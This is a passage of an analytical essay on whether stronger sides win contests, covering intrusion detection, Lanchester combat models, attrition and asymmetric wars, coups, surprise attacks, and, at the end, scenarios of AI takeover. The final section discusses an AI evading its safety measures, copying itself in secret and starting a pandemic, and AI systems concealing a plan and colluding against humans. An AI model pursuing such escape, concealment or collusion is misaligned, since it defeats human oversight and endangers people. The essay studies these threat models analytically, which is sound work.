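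An intruder who stays in a network must also avoid detection every day. Among incidents the security company Mandiant investigated, the median time from break-in to discovery was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before, according to *M-Trends 2026* (2026). The median was 146 days in 2015, according to a summary by Fixed Intel. If the chance of discovery were the same every day, these medians would mean a daily chance of about 0.5% in 2015 and about 5% in 2025, and an intruder's chance of staying hidden for a month would have fallen from 87% to 23%.

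Organisations discovered 52% of the 2025 intrusions themselves and learned of another 34% from outsiders. longform.social reports that the median time before discovery was nine days when organisations found the intrusion themselves and 25 days when outsiders told them. The difference fits Bejtlich's point about monitoring, though the two groups may also have faced different kinds of intruder.

These figures probably make intruders look easier to catch than they are, because they leave out every intrusion that nobody has discovered. Some of the fall in the median since 2015 may also come from a growing share of ransom attacks rather than better detection, because criminals who lock an organisation's files and demand a ransom reveal themselves on purpose.

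Early discovery also doesn't help if the intruder has already finished. TaoSecurity's *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009) acknowledges that brief intrusions that steal little data are harder to detect, but argues that the brevity and the small loss are both good for the defender. That is less reassuring against the criminal groups Mandiant now describes, which aim to do immediate damage and stop victims from recovering.

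Spies usually need more time. Mandiant (2026) attributes the recent rise in the median largely to some intruders who stay hidden longer, often in network-edge devices that lack standard monitoring. An intruder there may face a daily risk of detection much lower than 5%. At 0.5% a day, the intruder would have a 40% chance of remaining undetected for six months.

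## Do long wars favour the stronger side?

The number of battles a country must win to win a war varies. Rome lost three major battles to Hannibal between 218 and 216 BC and still won the war, while Austria made peace with Prussia in 1866 within weeks of losing one. The decisive events of a war could be its battles, its campaigns or the losses of individual soldiers. The stronger side should almost always win a war that consists of many small, independent engagements, but upsets should be common when a few battles decide the war.

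### Lanchester's equations

The best-known mathematical model of combat, which the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916, treats each soldier, tank or ship as a unit. Every unit can fire at every enemy unit, so each side suffers losses in proportion to the number of enemies still fighting. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, writes this as follows for R red units with effectiveness r and G green units with effectiveness g:

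dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rR

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that rR² − gG² stays constant during the battle. A side's strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. The numbers are squared because a larger force does more damage and spreads the enemy's fire over more units.

In MacKay's example, red has twice as many units but each green unit is three times as effective. Red's strength is 4 to green's 3, so red wins with half its units left. Each half of the red force has a strength of only 1, so if green can fight the halves one after the other, it beats both and has 58% of its units left.

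These equations don't include chance, so the side with the greater strength always wins. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) notes that simulations based on them match the records of particular historical battles poorly. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (Kearney and Martin, 2019) analyses a random version in which units die one at a time. If 12 units fight 10 equally effective ones, the smaller force has a 12/22 (55%) chance of suffering the next loss. Each loss a force suffers makes it more likely to suffer the next one too.

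The table gives the smaller force's chance of winning when everyone fights at once and when the units fight a series of duels, each of which either side is equally likely to win.

| Larger force | Smaller force | Smaller force wins, all at once | Smaller force wins, in duels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 23% | 33% |
| 30 | 25 | 12% | 25% |
| 60 | 50 | 5% | 17% |
| 120 | 100 | 1% | 9% |

The larger force has a 20% advantage in numbers in every row, but the smaller force wins less often as both forces grow. The square-root law applies here too, with casualties as the events. Early losses make further losses more likely in the first kind of battle, but one loss among 120 units barely changes the odds of the next. To win 95% of battles fought all at once, a force needs about 14 more units than an enemy with 100 (14%), but about 135 more than an enemy with 10,000 (1.35%).

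The table assumes that both sides fight to the last unit, which real armies seldom do. *Discrete Lanchester attrition models* (2024) examines forces that surrender as soon as they fall two, three or four units behind. If two forces have 100 units each and one is 10% more effective, the better force wins about 72% of the time in a fight to the end. If either side surrenders when it is two units behind, the battle ends after about four losses, so it has few decisive events despite the armies' size, and the better force wins only about 55% of the time.

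### Single battles and attrition

In History News Network's *The Short War Illusion*, the historian Cathal Nolan argues that attrition, the gradual wearing down of an enemy's men, money and morale, has decided most wars between great powers since at least the 17th century. In *Do Generals Matter?* (2019), he points out that Hannibal, Napoleon and Hitler all won hugely one-sided battles and then lost their wars. By contrast, the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz wrote that "Battles decide everything", quoted in a Hoover Institution review of Nolan's book *The Allure of Battle* (2017).

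Hannibal's war against Rome shows how a long war can favour the stronger side. He invaded Italy in 218 BC and destroyed a Roman army in each of his first three campaigns there, the last and largest at Cannae. The Roman Senate refused to negotiate when he offered terms. Rome raised new armies, avoided large battles with Hannibal himself, and fought Carthage in Spain and Sicily while he was in Italy. The Kirkus review of *The Allure of Battle* calls this a policy of attrition. Rome also won the last battle, at Zama in 202 BC, but by then Carthage had lost Spain and its main ally in Africa.

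In the gambler's ruin model, Hannibal won several large bets against an opponent with a much larger stake. Three defeats did not ruin Rome because it could replace its lost armies, which Hannibal could not do, and a longer war gave Rome more time to use its advantage in manpower. Military History Matters' *The Allure of Battle* explains that the idea of a decisive battle has appealed especially to leaders of weaker states, who need to avoid a long war of attrition.

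The war of 1866, by contrast, lasted about six weeks before a truce. Prussia and Austria fought over which of them would lead the German states, and on 3 July two armies of more than 200,000 men each met near Sadowa in Bohemia. Austria lost about 44,000 men, half of them as prisoners, and Prussia lost about 9,000. The two sides agreed the truce before the end of the month.

Whether a battle decides a war depends partly on whether the loser chooses to continue. Austria still had most of its army after Sadowa, and had beaten Prussia's ally Italy in June. But Prussia wanted Austria out of German affairs and demanded no Austrian land for itself, so Austria made peace rather than risk further defeats. Rome lost a larger share of its army at Cannae than Austria did at Sadowa, but fought on for another 15 years.

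Battles are therefore only loosely like points in a match. They differ greatly in importance, and a country can win most of them and still lose the war. IRSEM's *How do wars end* calls the battles of the last two centuries "waypoints" towards one side's exhaustion, and only rarely end points. Battles also affect one another. Early victories can make later ones easier, but Nolan finds that an aggressor's first successes often provoke other countries to form a coalition against it, which makes the rest of the war harder.

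Nolan argues from historical cases rather than a count of all wars, and his choice of cases may favour his conclusion. Wars that one battle ends within weeks have little chance to grow into major wars, so a history of major wars will include few of them. He also accepts that attrition is not the only cause of victory. RealClearHistory's *How Wars Are Won and Lost* (2017) quotes him conceding that "quick and complete victory" has sometimes been possible. His case is strongest for long wars in which both sides fight for survival and can mobilise everything they have.

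### How often does the stronger side win?

The number of soldiers is a poor measure of a country's strength. In the First World War, Russia had an army twice the size of Germany's and a larger military budget, but it sent men to the front without training or even rifles and had too few railways to move them. Beckley (2010) examines whether material resources or less tangible qualities make states effective in war. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2010), he finds that democracy and Western culture do not explain military power once he holds income per person constant.

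In later work, Beckley compared countries by their "net resources", roughly what they have left after feeding, policing and protecting their people. *The power of nations* (transnational.live, 2019) reports that the side with more net resources won 70% of disputes and nearly 80% of wars over the last two centuries.

The higher figure for wars fits the idea that more events favour the stronger side, but the difference is small. Under the square-root law, a favourite's chance rises from 70% to 80% if the contest has about 2.6 times as many independent events. A war usually involves far more fighting than a dispute, so the law implies a larger difference. Either the events of a war are closely linked or, as is likely, the countries that go to war differ from those that settle.

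### Very unequal wars

The stronger side does worse in some wars where its material advantage is very large. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) studied wars from 1800 to 1998. He measured each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure to allow for its other commitments. He included only wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. The weaker side won nearly 30% of these wars, and won more often over time.

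He attributes this to how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's armed forces, and an indirect one aims to destroy its will to fight. Indirect strategies include guerrilla warfare and what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, usually by attacking civilians. The weaker side can avoid the stronger side's power and prolong the war if the two sides use opposite approaches, but it has no such protection if they use the same one.

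| | Same approach | Opposite approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger side wins | 76% | 37% |
| Average length | 2.7 years | 4.9 years |

The war in Vietnam included both kinds of fighting. By Arreguín-Toft's measure, the United States and its allies were about 53 times as powerful as North Vietnam. American units did very well in pitched battles against regular forces, so North Vietnam moved more of its resources into the guerrilla war in the South. American firepower killed many civilians there, and the balance slowly turned against the United States. A strong side can change its approach too. Russia made little progress against guerrillas in the Caucasus after 1830 until it cut down the forests that sheltered them, and resistance collapsed in 1859.

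Strategy explains only part of the record. Arreguín-Toft's percentages imply that the two sides used opposite approaches in about 22 of 170 wars, and that the weaker side won about 14 of those. It won about 36 of the others, so most of its victories came in wars where his theory predicts defeat. The share of opposite-approach wars rose from 6% in 1800–49 to 22% in 1950–98. If the weaker side's success rate in each kind of war had stayed at its average, this increase would have raised its overall share of wins only from about 26% to 33%.

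Opposite-approach wars last longer on average, but this does not prove that length causes the stronger side to lose. A strong state that can win quickly does so, and the wars that become long therefore tend to be the harder ones. Arreguín-Toft also counted stalemates and wars still in progress as defeats for the stronger side, and such wars tend to be long.

The trend itself appears in other data. Lyall and Wilson's *Rage Against the Machines* (2009) covers 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005 in which the rebels used guerrilla warfare. Great powers defeated 81% of the insurgencies they fought before the First World War and only 40% afterwards. For other states, the rate fell from 80% to 33%. Lyall and Wilson count compromise settlements as failures for the state, so these figures do not mean that the rebels won all the remaining wars. They probably missed some 19th-century revolts that states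 crushed completely, which would make the real decline steeper.

Since all these rebels were guerrillas, a change in the weaker side's strategy cannot explain the decline. Lyall and Wilson attribute it mainly to armies replacing men with vehicles. Older armies took food and fodder from the places where they fought, often brutally, and so dealt constantly with local people. They learned who supported the rebels and could punish or reward selectively. A mechanised army brings its supplies from elsewhere, learns less, and is more likely to harm bystanders and drive them towards the rebels. States were also more likely to lose when they were occupiers or when the rebels had foreign support.

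On this account, a modern army gained an advantage in battle and lost one in the kind of contest that an insurgency involves.

### When the stronger side gives up first

France ruled Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of only 15,000 men. From 1946 the Vietnamese fought a guerrilla war, and by 1954 nearly 200,000 French troops could not hold the country. Mack (1975) argues in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* that the weaker side wins such wars by exhausting its opponent's political ability to continue.

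The insurgents face occupation but cannot invade the great power's homeland, so its survival is not in danger. The war is therefore "total" for the insurgents and "limited" for the great power, whose government must justify every casualty and tax rise against other uses of the same resources. At the peak of the ground war in Vietnam, American troops there amounted to only about a quarter of one per cent of the US population. The United States had the means to send more, but public opposition made that increasingly difficult.

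A battle in such a war can matter far more or far less than its military result suggests. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, the Vietnamese destroyed a force that made up only 3% of French troops in Indochina, and France lost the will to continue. In Algeria, the French army broke the rebels' organisation in the capital, and the rebels never regained the military initiative. France still left within four years, partly because the army's use of torture had strengthened opposition at home. The Tet offensive in Vietnam in early 1968 was a military defeat for the communists who launched it, but it turned American politics against the war.

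A simple model shows why winning most battles may not be enough to win a war. Suppose the stronger side wins 90% of battles, but its public will tolerate only 50, whatever the results. To win the war, the stronger side must win enough of those 50 battles to make the weaker side give up.

| Defeats the weaker side will accept before giving up | Stronger side wins the war |
|---|---|
| 40 | 99% |
| 45 | 62% |
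| 48 | 11% |
| More than 50 | 0% |

The stronger side has the same edge in each battle in every row. In the last row, it would lose the war even if it won every battle. Mack quotes Henry Kissinger's 1969 summary of this rule: "The guerrilla wins if he does not lose."

The main objection to a simple argument from compounding is that the stronger side may win nearly every battle in a longer war, but each one reduces its willingness to accept further losses. The contest gradually changes from a test of force into a test of how much loss each side will accept, and the stronger side may accept less. Nolan's great powers faced this problem to a lesser degree, because defeat threatened both sides and neither could just withdraw. Their long wars gave the side with more people and factories time to use them.

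Mack expected the problem to affect dictatorships as well as democracies, since any ruling group may divide over the cost of a war. Arreguín-Toft objects that power is a poor guide to how much a state cares about winning. Britain fought two small republics in southern Africa from 1899 to 1902 because it believed the security of its empire depended on the result. A great power may also become more determined once its reputation is at stake. He adds that Mack's theory does not explain why some very unequal wars end quickly, or why, for similar gaps in power, weak sides have won more often over time. Tolerance for cost therefore needs to be estimated separately from the balance of force.

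### Wars that never start

All these records leave out conflicts that countries settled without fighting. If both sides can see who would win, the weaker one often does better to concede. The wars that are fought therefore include an unusually large share of close contests and cases where at least one side misjudged its chances. The Wilson Quarterly quotes Beckley as calling "false optimism" a fundamental cause of most wars.

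Suppose that in 60 of 100 disputes the stronger side would win a war 95% of the time, and in the other 40 it would win 60% of the time. If every dispute led to war, the stronger side would win 81% of the wars. If the weaker side conceded in 50 of the 60 one-sided disputes, only 50 wars would remain, and the stronger side would win 67% of them. The stronger side would be equally powerful in both cases, but in the second it would prevail in 50 disputes without a war.

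Selection can also work in the other direction, because strong states may avoid wars they expect to be long and costly, which removes some of their likely defeats from the record. The net effect is hard to measure because threats that never led to fighting may not appear in a list of wars. Beckley's figure of nearly 80% is therefore an estimate of how often the stronger side wins the wars that countries choose to fight. The rate for two countries picked at random and forced to fight to the end could be well above or below it.

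## Why can coups and surprise attacks beat a stronger side?

A coup is an illegal attempt by people inside a state to remove its leader. The plotters usually command only a small part of the armed forces, yet about half of the coup attempts since 1950 have succeeded. A surprise attack can give a weaker country a similar advantage. In both cases, the attacker tries to win before the other side can use most of its strength.

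A coup reduces the number of decisive events. Suppose a government's forces have an 80% chance of winning any one clash with the plotters. They would win a majority of 21 independent clashes 99.9% of the time, but if a single clash decides everything, the plotters win 20% of the time. A coup is therefore a kind of bold play, in which the weaker side stakes all it has on one attempt.

### The points a government depends on

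In the strategist Edward Luttwak's 1968 handbook, *Coup d'État*, the plotters infiltrate a small but critical part of the state and use it to cut the government off from the rest. They do not have to defeat the army, because most of its units are too far from the capital to matter in the first few hours.

The plotters first work out which units could reach the capital in time. They recruit key officers in some of these and plan to delay the others. On the night, separate teams move against their targets at about the same time. They seize the leader's residence, arrest the people who could organise resistance, block the roads into the city and cut its communications. They take one broadcasting station for their own use and silence the others. Then they announce that they are in charge, and spend the following days getting the army, the civil service and the public to obey them.

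To respond to a coup, a loyal commander outside the capital has to hear of it, confirm the report, receive an order, assemble troops and reach the city. If each of these five steps has a 95% chance of happening in time, the unit has a 77% chance of arriving. If the plotters disrupt communications and each step's chance falls to 70%, the unit's chance falls to 17%. With ten such units acting independently, there would still be an 84% chance that at least one arrives. But all ten may depend on the same minister, headquarters or telephone exchange, in which case the plotters can stop them all by seizing that one target.

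The plotters must also succeed at every step. If they must take five targets and have a 90% chance at each, they take all five 59% of the time. They also have to keep the plot secret. If each recruit has a 2% chance of informing on the others, a plot with 20 recruits leaks a third of the time and one with 100 recruits leaks 87% of the time. Adding recruits therefore strengthens the attack but makes it more likely to be exposed before it begins.

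### Soldiers join the side they expect to win

Even after a perfect operation, the plotters hold only a few buildings, which the army could take back. In *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh tries to explain why the army so often does not, using 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. He prefers to see a coup as a coordination game, in which each player does best by making the same choice as the others. The two other views he considers treat a coup as a battle, which the side with more firepower should win, or as an election among officers, which the side with more support should win.

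Most officers want above all to avoid ending up on the losing side, which could mean prison or death, and to avoid a civil war within the army. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that people find it hard to judge during a coup whether it could succeed, and that a wrong choice is extremely dangerous. Each officer therefore tries to guess what the others will do.

Suppose an officer loses 10 units by ending up on the losing side and 2 by acting against their own political preference. An officer who supports the government and thinks the coup will succeed with probability p expects to lose 10p by staying loyal and 10(1 − p) + 2 by joining the coup, so joining is better if p is above 60%. By the same calculation, an officer who supports the coup will join only if p is above 40%. Preferences therefore affect the choice only when p is between 40% and 60%. When nearly everyone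 believes the coup has a 70% chance, even its opponents join it, and when they believe it has a 30% chance, even its supporters stay away.

Army units' choices of side in a coup are closely linked, so a large army may provide very few independent events. Suppose each of 101 units has a 20% chance of siding with the plotters. If the units choose independently, the plotters will almost never win over a majority, but if all 101 follow the same signal, the plotters will get the whole army 20% of the time.

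Small accidents can also decide how far a coup spreads. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of this process in 1978, using a riot as his example. Applied to a coup with 100 commanders, the first rebels unprompted, the second joins once one other has rebelled, the third once two have, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the commander who would have joined after five others waits for six instead, the coup stops at five, even though the commanders' opinions are almost the same as before.

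Plotters want the broadcasting station because a broadcast reaches every officer at once, and each knows that the others have heard it too. A private telephone call can persuade one commander that the coup is winning, but that commander still won't know what the others believe. Singh calls the aim "making a fact", which means convincing everyone that the coup has already succeeded so that resistance looks pointless. A small force holding the main radio station may therefore gain more than a larger one holding a barracks. The plotters still depend on thousands of human judgements, unless AI systems could do the soldiers' work.

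*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) compares a coup to a joke by the writer Northcote Parkinson about swaying a parliamentary vote. In the joke, the organiser surrounds the undecided members with colleagues who all vote the same way, and the undecided members follow.

### How often do coups succeed?

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, count a coup attempt when the military or other elites within the state openly and illegally try to unseat the chief executive. This excludes rebellions, popular protests, foreign invasions and leaders who seize extra powers for themselves. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold that Powell and Thyne admit is somewhat arbitrary. They include attempts by civilian officials because the army often decides later whether to support them, so counting only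 military coups would overrepresent successful attempts. In Senegal in 1962, for example, Prime Minister Mamadou Dia's attempt failed because he could not win support throughout the military.

Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts, and a later version of their data, in VOA's *Coups in Africa*, has 492. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois uses a broader definition and also lists conspiracies that never became attempts.

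| Data | Events | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 49.7% |
| Powell and Thyne, 1950 to October 2023 | 492 | 245 | 49.8% |
| Cline Center, 1945 to early 2026, attempts only | 880 | 472 | 54% |
| Cline Center, including conspiracies | 1,161 | 472 | 41% |

On 29 August 2026, Powell and Thyne provisionally added that day's attempt in Niger and said substantial revisions were coming, so these totals will change.

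In Africa, coup attempts succeeded 61% of the time in the 1960s, 36% in the 2000s and 64% between 2020 and 2023, though the last figure covers only 14 attempts. Worldwide, 12 of 18 attempts succeeded from 2003 to 2010, but even if each attempt had only an even chance, 12 or more would succeed about 12% of the time. The measured rate can also depend on how coup attempts are defined. Pew Research Center, using data from the Center for Systemic Peace, found that only a quarter of the 24 attempts between 2010 and late 2017 had succeeded.

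The success rate of one half applies only to attempts that began. Powell and Thyne exclude plots and rumours because the press often misses them and because governments invent plots to justify repression. In October 2000, Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, and nobody can know whether they would have acted. Counting the Cline Center's conspiracies lowers the success rate from 54% to 41%, but these include only plots that became public. If half of all serious plots collapsed in secret before an attempt, a success rate of 50% for attempts would mean 25% for plots.

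Plotters also mostly act when they think their chances are good, since they may die if they fail. We therefore can't use the data to estimate how a randomly chosen small group would do against a randomly chosen government, though its chances would surely be much worse than even.

Coup attempts led from the top of the military succeed much more often than those led from the middle or lower ranks. In Singh's theory, this is because generals can call meetings, telephone other commanders and issue orders that look normal. Officers in the middle have troops but less authority, so they need a broadcast to reach the rest of the army. Junior soldiers usually have to start with a mutiny, which gives the government time to react. Senior plotters may also attract support because they are already powerful, so part of the difference could come from strength rather than better coordination.

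Coups led by senior officials can still fail. The men who detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, in August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the state security service. They failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who defied them from the top of a tank in Moscow. Soviet state television showed some of this on its evening news, and viewers could see that the plotters were not in full control. The coup collapsed after three days, so Powell and Thyne count it as a failure.

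### Niger in 2023 and Turkey in 2016

On 26 July 2023, soldiers of Niger's presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum in his palace. Their commander, General Abdourahamane Tiani, had led the guard for twelve years, according to allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* (2026). The regular army was much larger and could have surrounded the palace. That evening, ten officers from different parts of the security forces appeared on state television and declared Bazoum's government over.

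The coup's success depended on the army's response. On 27 July the army's command endorsed the officers' declaration, saying that it wanted to avoid deadly fighting between the forces. The army was strong enough to resist but chose not to, as the coordination theory would predict. West African governments then imposed sanctions and threatened to restore Bazoum by force, but the junta stayed in power.

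The plotters in Turkey on 15 July 2016 had more firepower. Middle East Transparent's *Military coup attempt failed to control information* describes soldiers blocking the bridges over the Bosphorus, jets flying low over Istanbul and Ankara, and air strikes on parliament. The plotters detained the chief of the general staff, but he refused to join them. Troops sent to capture President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan at his holiday hotel arrived after he had left.

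The plotters took over the state broadcaster, TRT, and forced a presenter to read their statement. In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook*, Singh criticises this choice because the statement was anonymous and no leader appeared to vouch for it. Officers watching at home could not tell who was behind the coup or how much of the army supported it.

The plotters also left a private channel, CNN Türk, on the air. Erdoğan reached it by video call and urged people to go out into the streets. The Intercept (2016) notes that the plotters never controlled the telephone and internet networks either, and that they forced CNN Türk off the air only later that night, when the coup was already failing. The Express Tribune describes the call as a crucial turning point. The call showed that the president was alive and free, which made the plotters' claim to control the country look false.

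A single case doesn't show how much the call mattered compared with Erdoğan's escape or the refusal of senior commanders to join. The two decisive failures were closely connected, however, because Erdoğan could not have made the call if he had been captured.

More recent cases show that holding a television station is not enough for a coup to succeed. In December 2025, soldiers in Benin announced on state television that they had taken power, but the government regained full control a day later, according to allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*. ADF reports that regional forces and the Nigerian Air Force had intervened. Less than two weeks earlier, a named senior officer in Guinea-Bissau, with a group of officers beside him, had made a similar announcement in a coup that succeeded. The broadcasts may have differed in credibility, but the two coups also had different forces behind them.

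Tiani himself faced an attempt on 29 August 2026. State media described the attackers as "hundreds of disaffected soldiers", according to The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026), and most accounts say they were young men from the front lines. They attacked the airport and the palace and briefly held the state television building, according to cash.ch's *Russlands Africa Corps hilft Niger bei Soldaten-Aufstand* (2026). Loyal forces defeated them within hours with Russian help, and state television broadcast the arrests live, so the rest of the army could see who was winning.

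### Why warning fails

A surprise attacker tries to do to another country's armed forces what coup plotters do to their own government. Richard Betts argues in *Surprise Attack* (1982) that the victims usually have some warning. They more often fail in responding to it, because leaders doubt the evidence, wait for more or decide that a full alert would be too costly or provocative. Attackers can add to the doubt through deception, and may change the date several times, so that even a warning that was correct when given turns out to be wrong.

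False alarms are a large part of the problem. Suppose an attack comes in one week out of 500, and analysts see worrying signs before 80% of attacks but also in 5% of ordinary weeks. When they see such signs, the chance of an attack that week is only about 3%. A country that mobilised every time would do so needlessly two or three times a year, at great expense, and its leaders would soon stop trusting the warnings. Israel prepared for an Egyptian attack in the spring of 1973 that never came. When Egypt and Syria did attack that October, most Israeli reservists were still at home.

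Before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in Hawaii, the Americans knew that war was close but not where it would start. American commanders in the Pacific received a "war warning" on 27 November 1941, ten days before the attack, but the likely targets it listed were in Southeast Asia. On the morning of the attack, radar operators in Hawaii detected the approaching aircraft, but an officer assumed they were American bombers due from the mainland.

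Striking first can give a side a very large advantage. In Lanchester's model, a force's strength is proportional to the square of its numbers, so a side that destroys half of an equal force in a first strike then has a four-to-one advantage in strength. A side with only two thirds as many units as its opponent can match its opponent's numbers by destroying a third of the opponent's units in the first strike.

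### June 1967 and December 1941

In the weeks before the 1967 war, Egypt moved troops into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Both sides expected war, but Israel chose its timing. On the morning of 5 June, nearly all of Israel's combat aircraft flew low towards Egypt's air bases and arrived just after the Egyptian dawn patrols had landed. The Israeli aircraft bombed the runways first to stop Egyptian planes from taking off, then returned to destroy those planes on the ground. Egypt lost about 300 aircraft that day and Israel about 20.

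Before the strike, Israel had roughly 200 combat aircraft and Egypt roughly 420. If the aircraft and pilots had been equally good, Egypt would have had more than four times Israel's strength under Lanchester's model. After the strike, Israel had about 180 aircraft and Egypt about 120, so on the same assumption Israel would have had more than twice Egypt's strength. Israel attacked the Jordanian and Syrian air forces the same day. Egypt's army in Sinai then had to fight and retreat without air cover, and the war ended on 10 June.

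Israel was only partly the weaker side. It had fewer aircraft, but its pilots and ground crews were much better trained, and American intelligence had expected it to win no matter who struck first. The air strike let Israel win faster and with fewer losses, and probably made its victory more certain.

Japan achieved similar surprise on 7 December 1941. About 350 aircraft from six carriers attacked Pearl Harbor in two waves, killed about 2,400 Americans, and sank or damaged all eight battleships there. Japan lost 29 aircraft. But the American carriers were at sea, and the attackers left the repair yards, the submarine base and the fuel tanks largely intact. The US Navy eventually returned six of the eight battleships to service.

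Isoroku Yamamoto, the Japanese admiral who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned his prime minister that he could promise success only for the first six months or a year. In June 1942, six months after the attack, American carrier aircraft sank four of the six Japanese carriers that had taken part. During the war the United States built roughly four times as many military aircraft as Japan. Japan's leaders had hoped that the United States would tire of the war and negotiate, as great powers sometimes do in distant wars. The attack made a negotiated peace much less likely by uniting Americans behind the war.

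The advantage from a surprise attack shrinks as the stronger side replaces its losses. Suppose two sides have 100 aircraft each, and one destroys half of the other's in a first strike. The attacker then builds two a month and the victim eight. The victim makes up its deficit of 50 aircraft in a little over eight months and is well ahead after two years, but its faster production makes little difference if the war ends in a week.

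A first strike can decide a war between unequal sides if the loser cannot rebuild, or bring up its remaining forces, before the war ends. After Israel's strike in 1967, Egypt could not replace its air force in the six days the war lasted. The strike decided only that war, since Egypt later rebuilt with Soviet help and was able to attack Israel again in 1973. The United States lost battleships at Pearl Harbor but kept its carriers, shipyards and factories, and had years in which to use them. A successful coup leaves the loser even less to fight with, because the plotters now control the army and the treasury.

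## Would a conflict between humans and AI have many stages or few?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI, argue that humans would lose a conflict with a much smarter AI, although nobody can foresee how. They use chess as an analogy in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A person would have to play at least as well as the chess program Stockfish to predict each of its moves, but it is easy to predict that Stockfish will beat a human. Likewise, they write, the smarter an AI is, the harder its actions are to predict and the more likely it is to get what it wants.

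They attribute this to what each player knows. The rules of chess determine the result of every line of play, but no player can work through them all, and the stronger player knows more of the results. If Stockfish makes an odd-looking move, the observer should conclude that it has found something they missed. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes the loss of human control as the one "easy call" in the book's argument.

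### What the chess comparison requires

The forecast about Stockfish is reliable because people have watched chess engines play very many games. The two sides start with equal pieces, and the game lasts long enough for a weaker player to make many mistakes. A forecast about AI needs similar support. The AI must have an edge in the events that decide the conflict, and either the edge must be very large or there must be many events. Winning most of those events must also be enough to win the conflict.

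| AI's chance in each event | Wins a single event | Wins most of 11 | Wins most of 101 | Wins all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 63% | 84% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 70% | 92% | over 99.9% | 2% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 31% |
| 99% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 90% |

An AI that wins 99% of events gains little from a long contest. The number of events matters most when the AI's edge is moderate, or when one failure ruins its plan. An AI that wins 90% of events is almost certain to win a majority of 11, but it would probably lose if it had to win all 11.

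Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI's edge would be enormous. They compare the conflict to cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army. The cavalry would lose however many battles there were. But there is no record of contests between humanity and a superhuman AI from which to estimate the edge. Humans would also start with nearly all the weapons, factories and computers, and even the best chess engines often lose when they start with too few pieces. Someone who is 80% sure the AI would be stronger can be at most about 80% sure it would win a long contest.

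### Five scenarios compared

Published scenarios differ greatly in how many decisive events they contain. The last column of the table shows which side would gain if the scenario had more events of the same kind.

| Scenario | Decisive events | What the side seeking power needs | More events would favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed strike by one AI | About seven steps in a chain | Success at every step | Humans |
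| Many AI systems acting together | A long hidden build-up, then open conflict | Secrecy first, then a majority of the clashes | Humans during the build-up, the larger force afterwards |
| *AI 2027* | One human decision, then a build-up | One careless decision | The AI systems |
| Small group using AI | A few targets, taken quickly | Control before others can respond | The government |
| Gradual disempowerment | Very many economic and political choices | A majority of the choices | The side with the edge in a typical choice |

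*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) outlines a story from Yudkowsky and Soares's book about an AI called Sable. Sable gets past its safety measures, steals a copy of itself and runs that copy in secret. It then gains access to laboratories, starts a pandemic, makes itself far more intelligent and invents a powerful new manufacturing method. Kraus points out that every obstacle in the story is also an opportunity for humans to stop the AI, for example with better security at AI companies and laboratories.

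If Sable had to complete all seven steps, it would succeed 48% of the time with an independent 90% chance at each, and 8% of the time with a 70% chance. An AI with those chances at each step would probably do better than this, because the steps are linked. A system capable of the hardest step could probably manage most of the others, and might have another route if one failed. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* stresses that the book offers the story as one possible scenario, not as a forecast. The chance of a takeover by any route is higher than the chance of a takeover by this one.

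Because Sable conceals itself, the humans in the story do not know that they have an opponent until the pandemic, so at each step before then Sable faces routine precautions rather than active opposition. Kraus finds it hard to believe that Sable's developer would do no real safety testing of a system that can solve the most famous open problem in mathematics, or that nobody would suspect an AI of causing the plague even after several years.

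Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems acting together could defeat humanity even if none of them were smarter than a capable person. He assumes that training the first such system takes 10³⁰ calculations and running it takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and the copies could earn money to pay for more.

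In Karnofsky's scenario, companies and governments use AI systems throughout the economy. The systems mostly behave well while their numbers grow, and hold off on attacking until they can act together with a chance of success. They also need a place where humans cannot shut them down. Once open conflict starts, he writes, "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans." That stage would have many decisive events, and a long war would favour whichever side had more resources and could replace its losses.

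The build-up is riskier for the AI systems, because one of them could expose the plan. Suppose 1,000 systems are involved and each has a 0.5% chance of giving it away. If they act independently, the plan stays secret less than 1% of the time. If they are copies that all behave alike, it stays secret 99.5% of the time. Copies also share weaknesses, so a defence that works against one may work against them all.

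A common objection is that AI systems belonging to different companies and countries would keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this does not help if the systems share goals that conflict with human ones and are willing to cooperate. Kraus answers that developers might be able to prevent widespread collusion without giving AI systems exactly the goals humans intend. They disagree largely about whether the systems count as many independent actors or as one.

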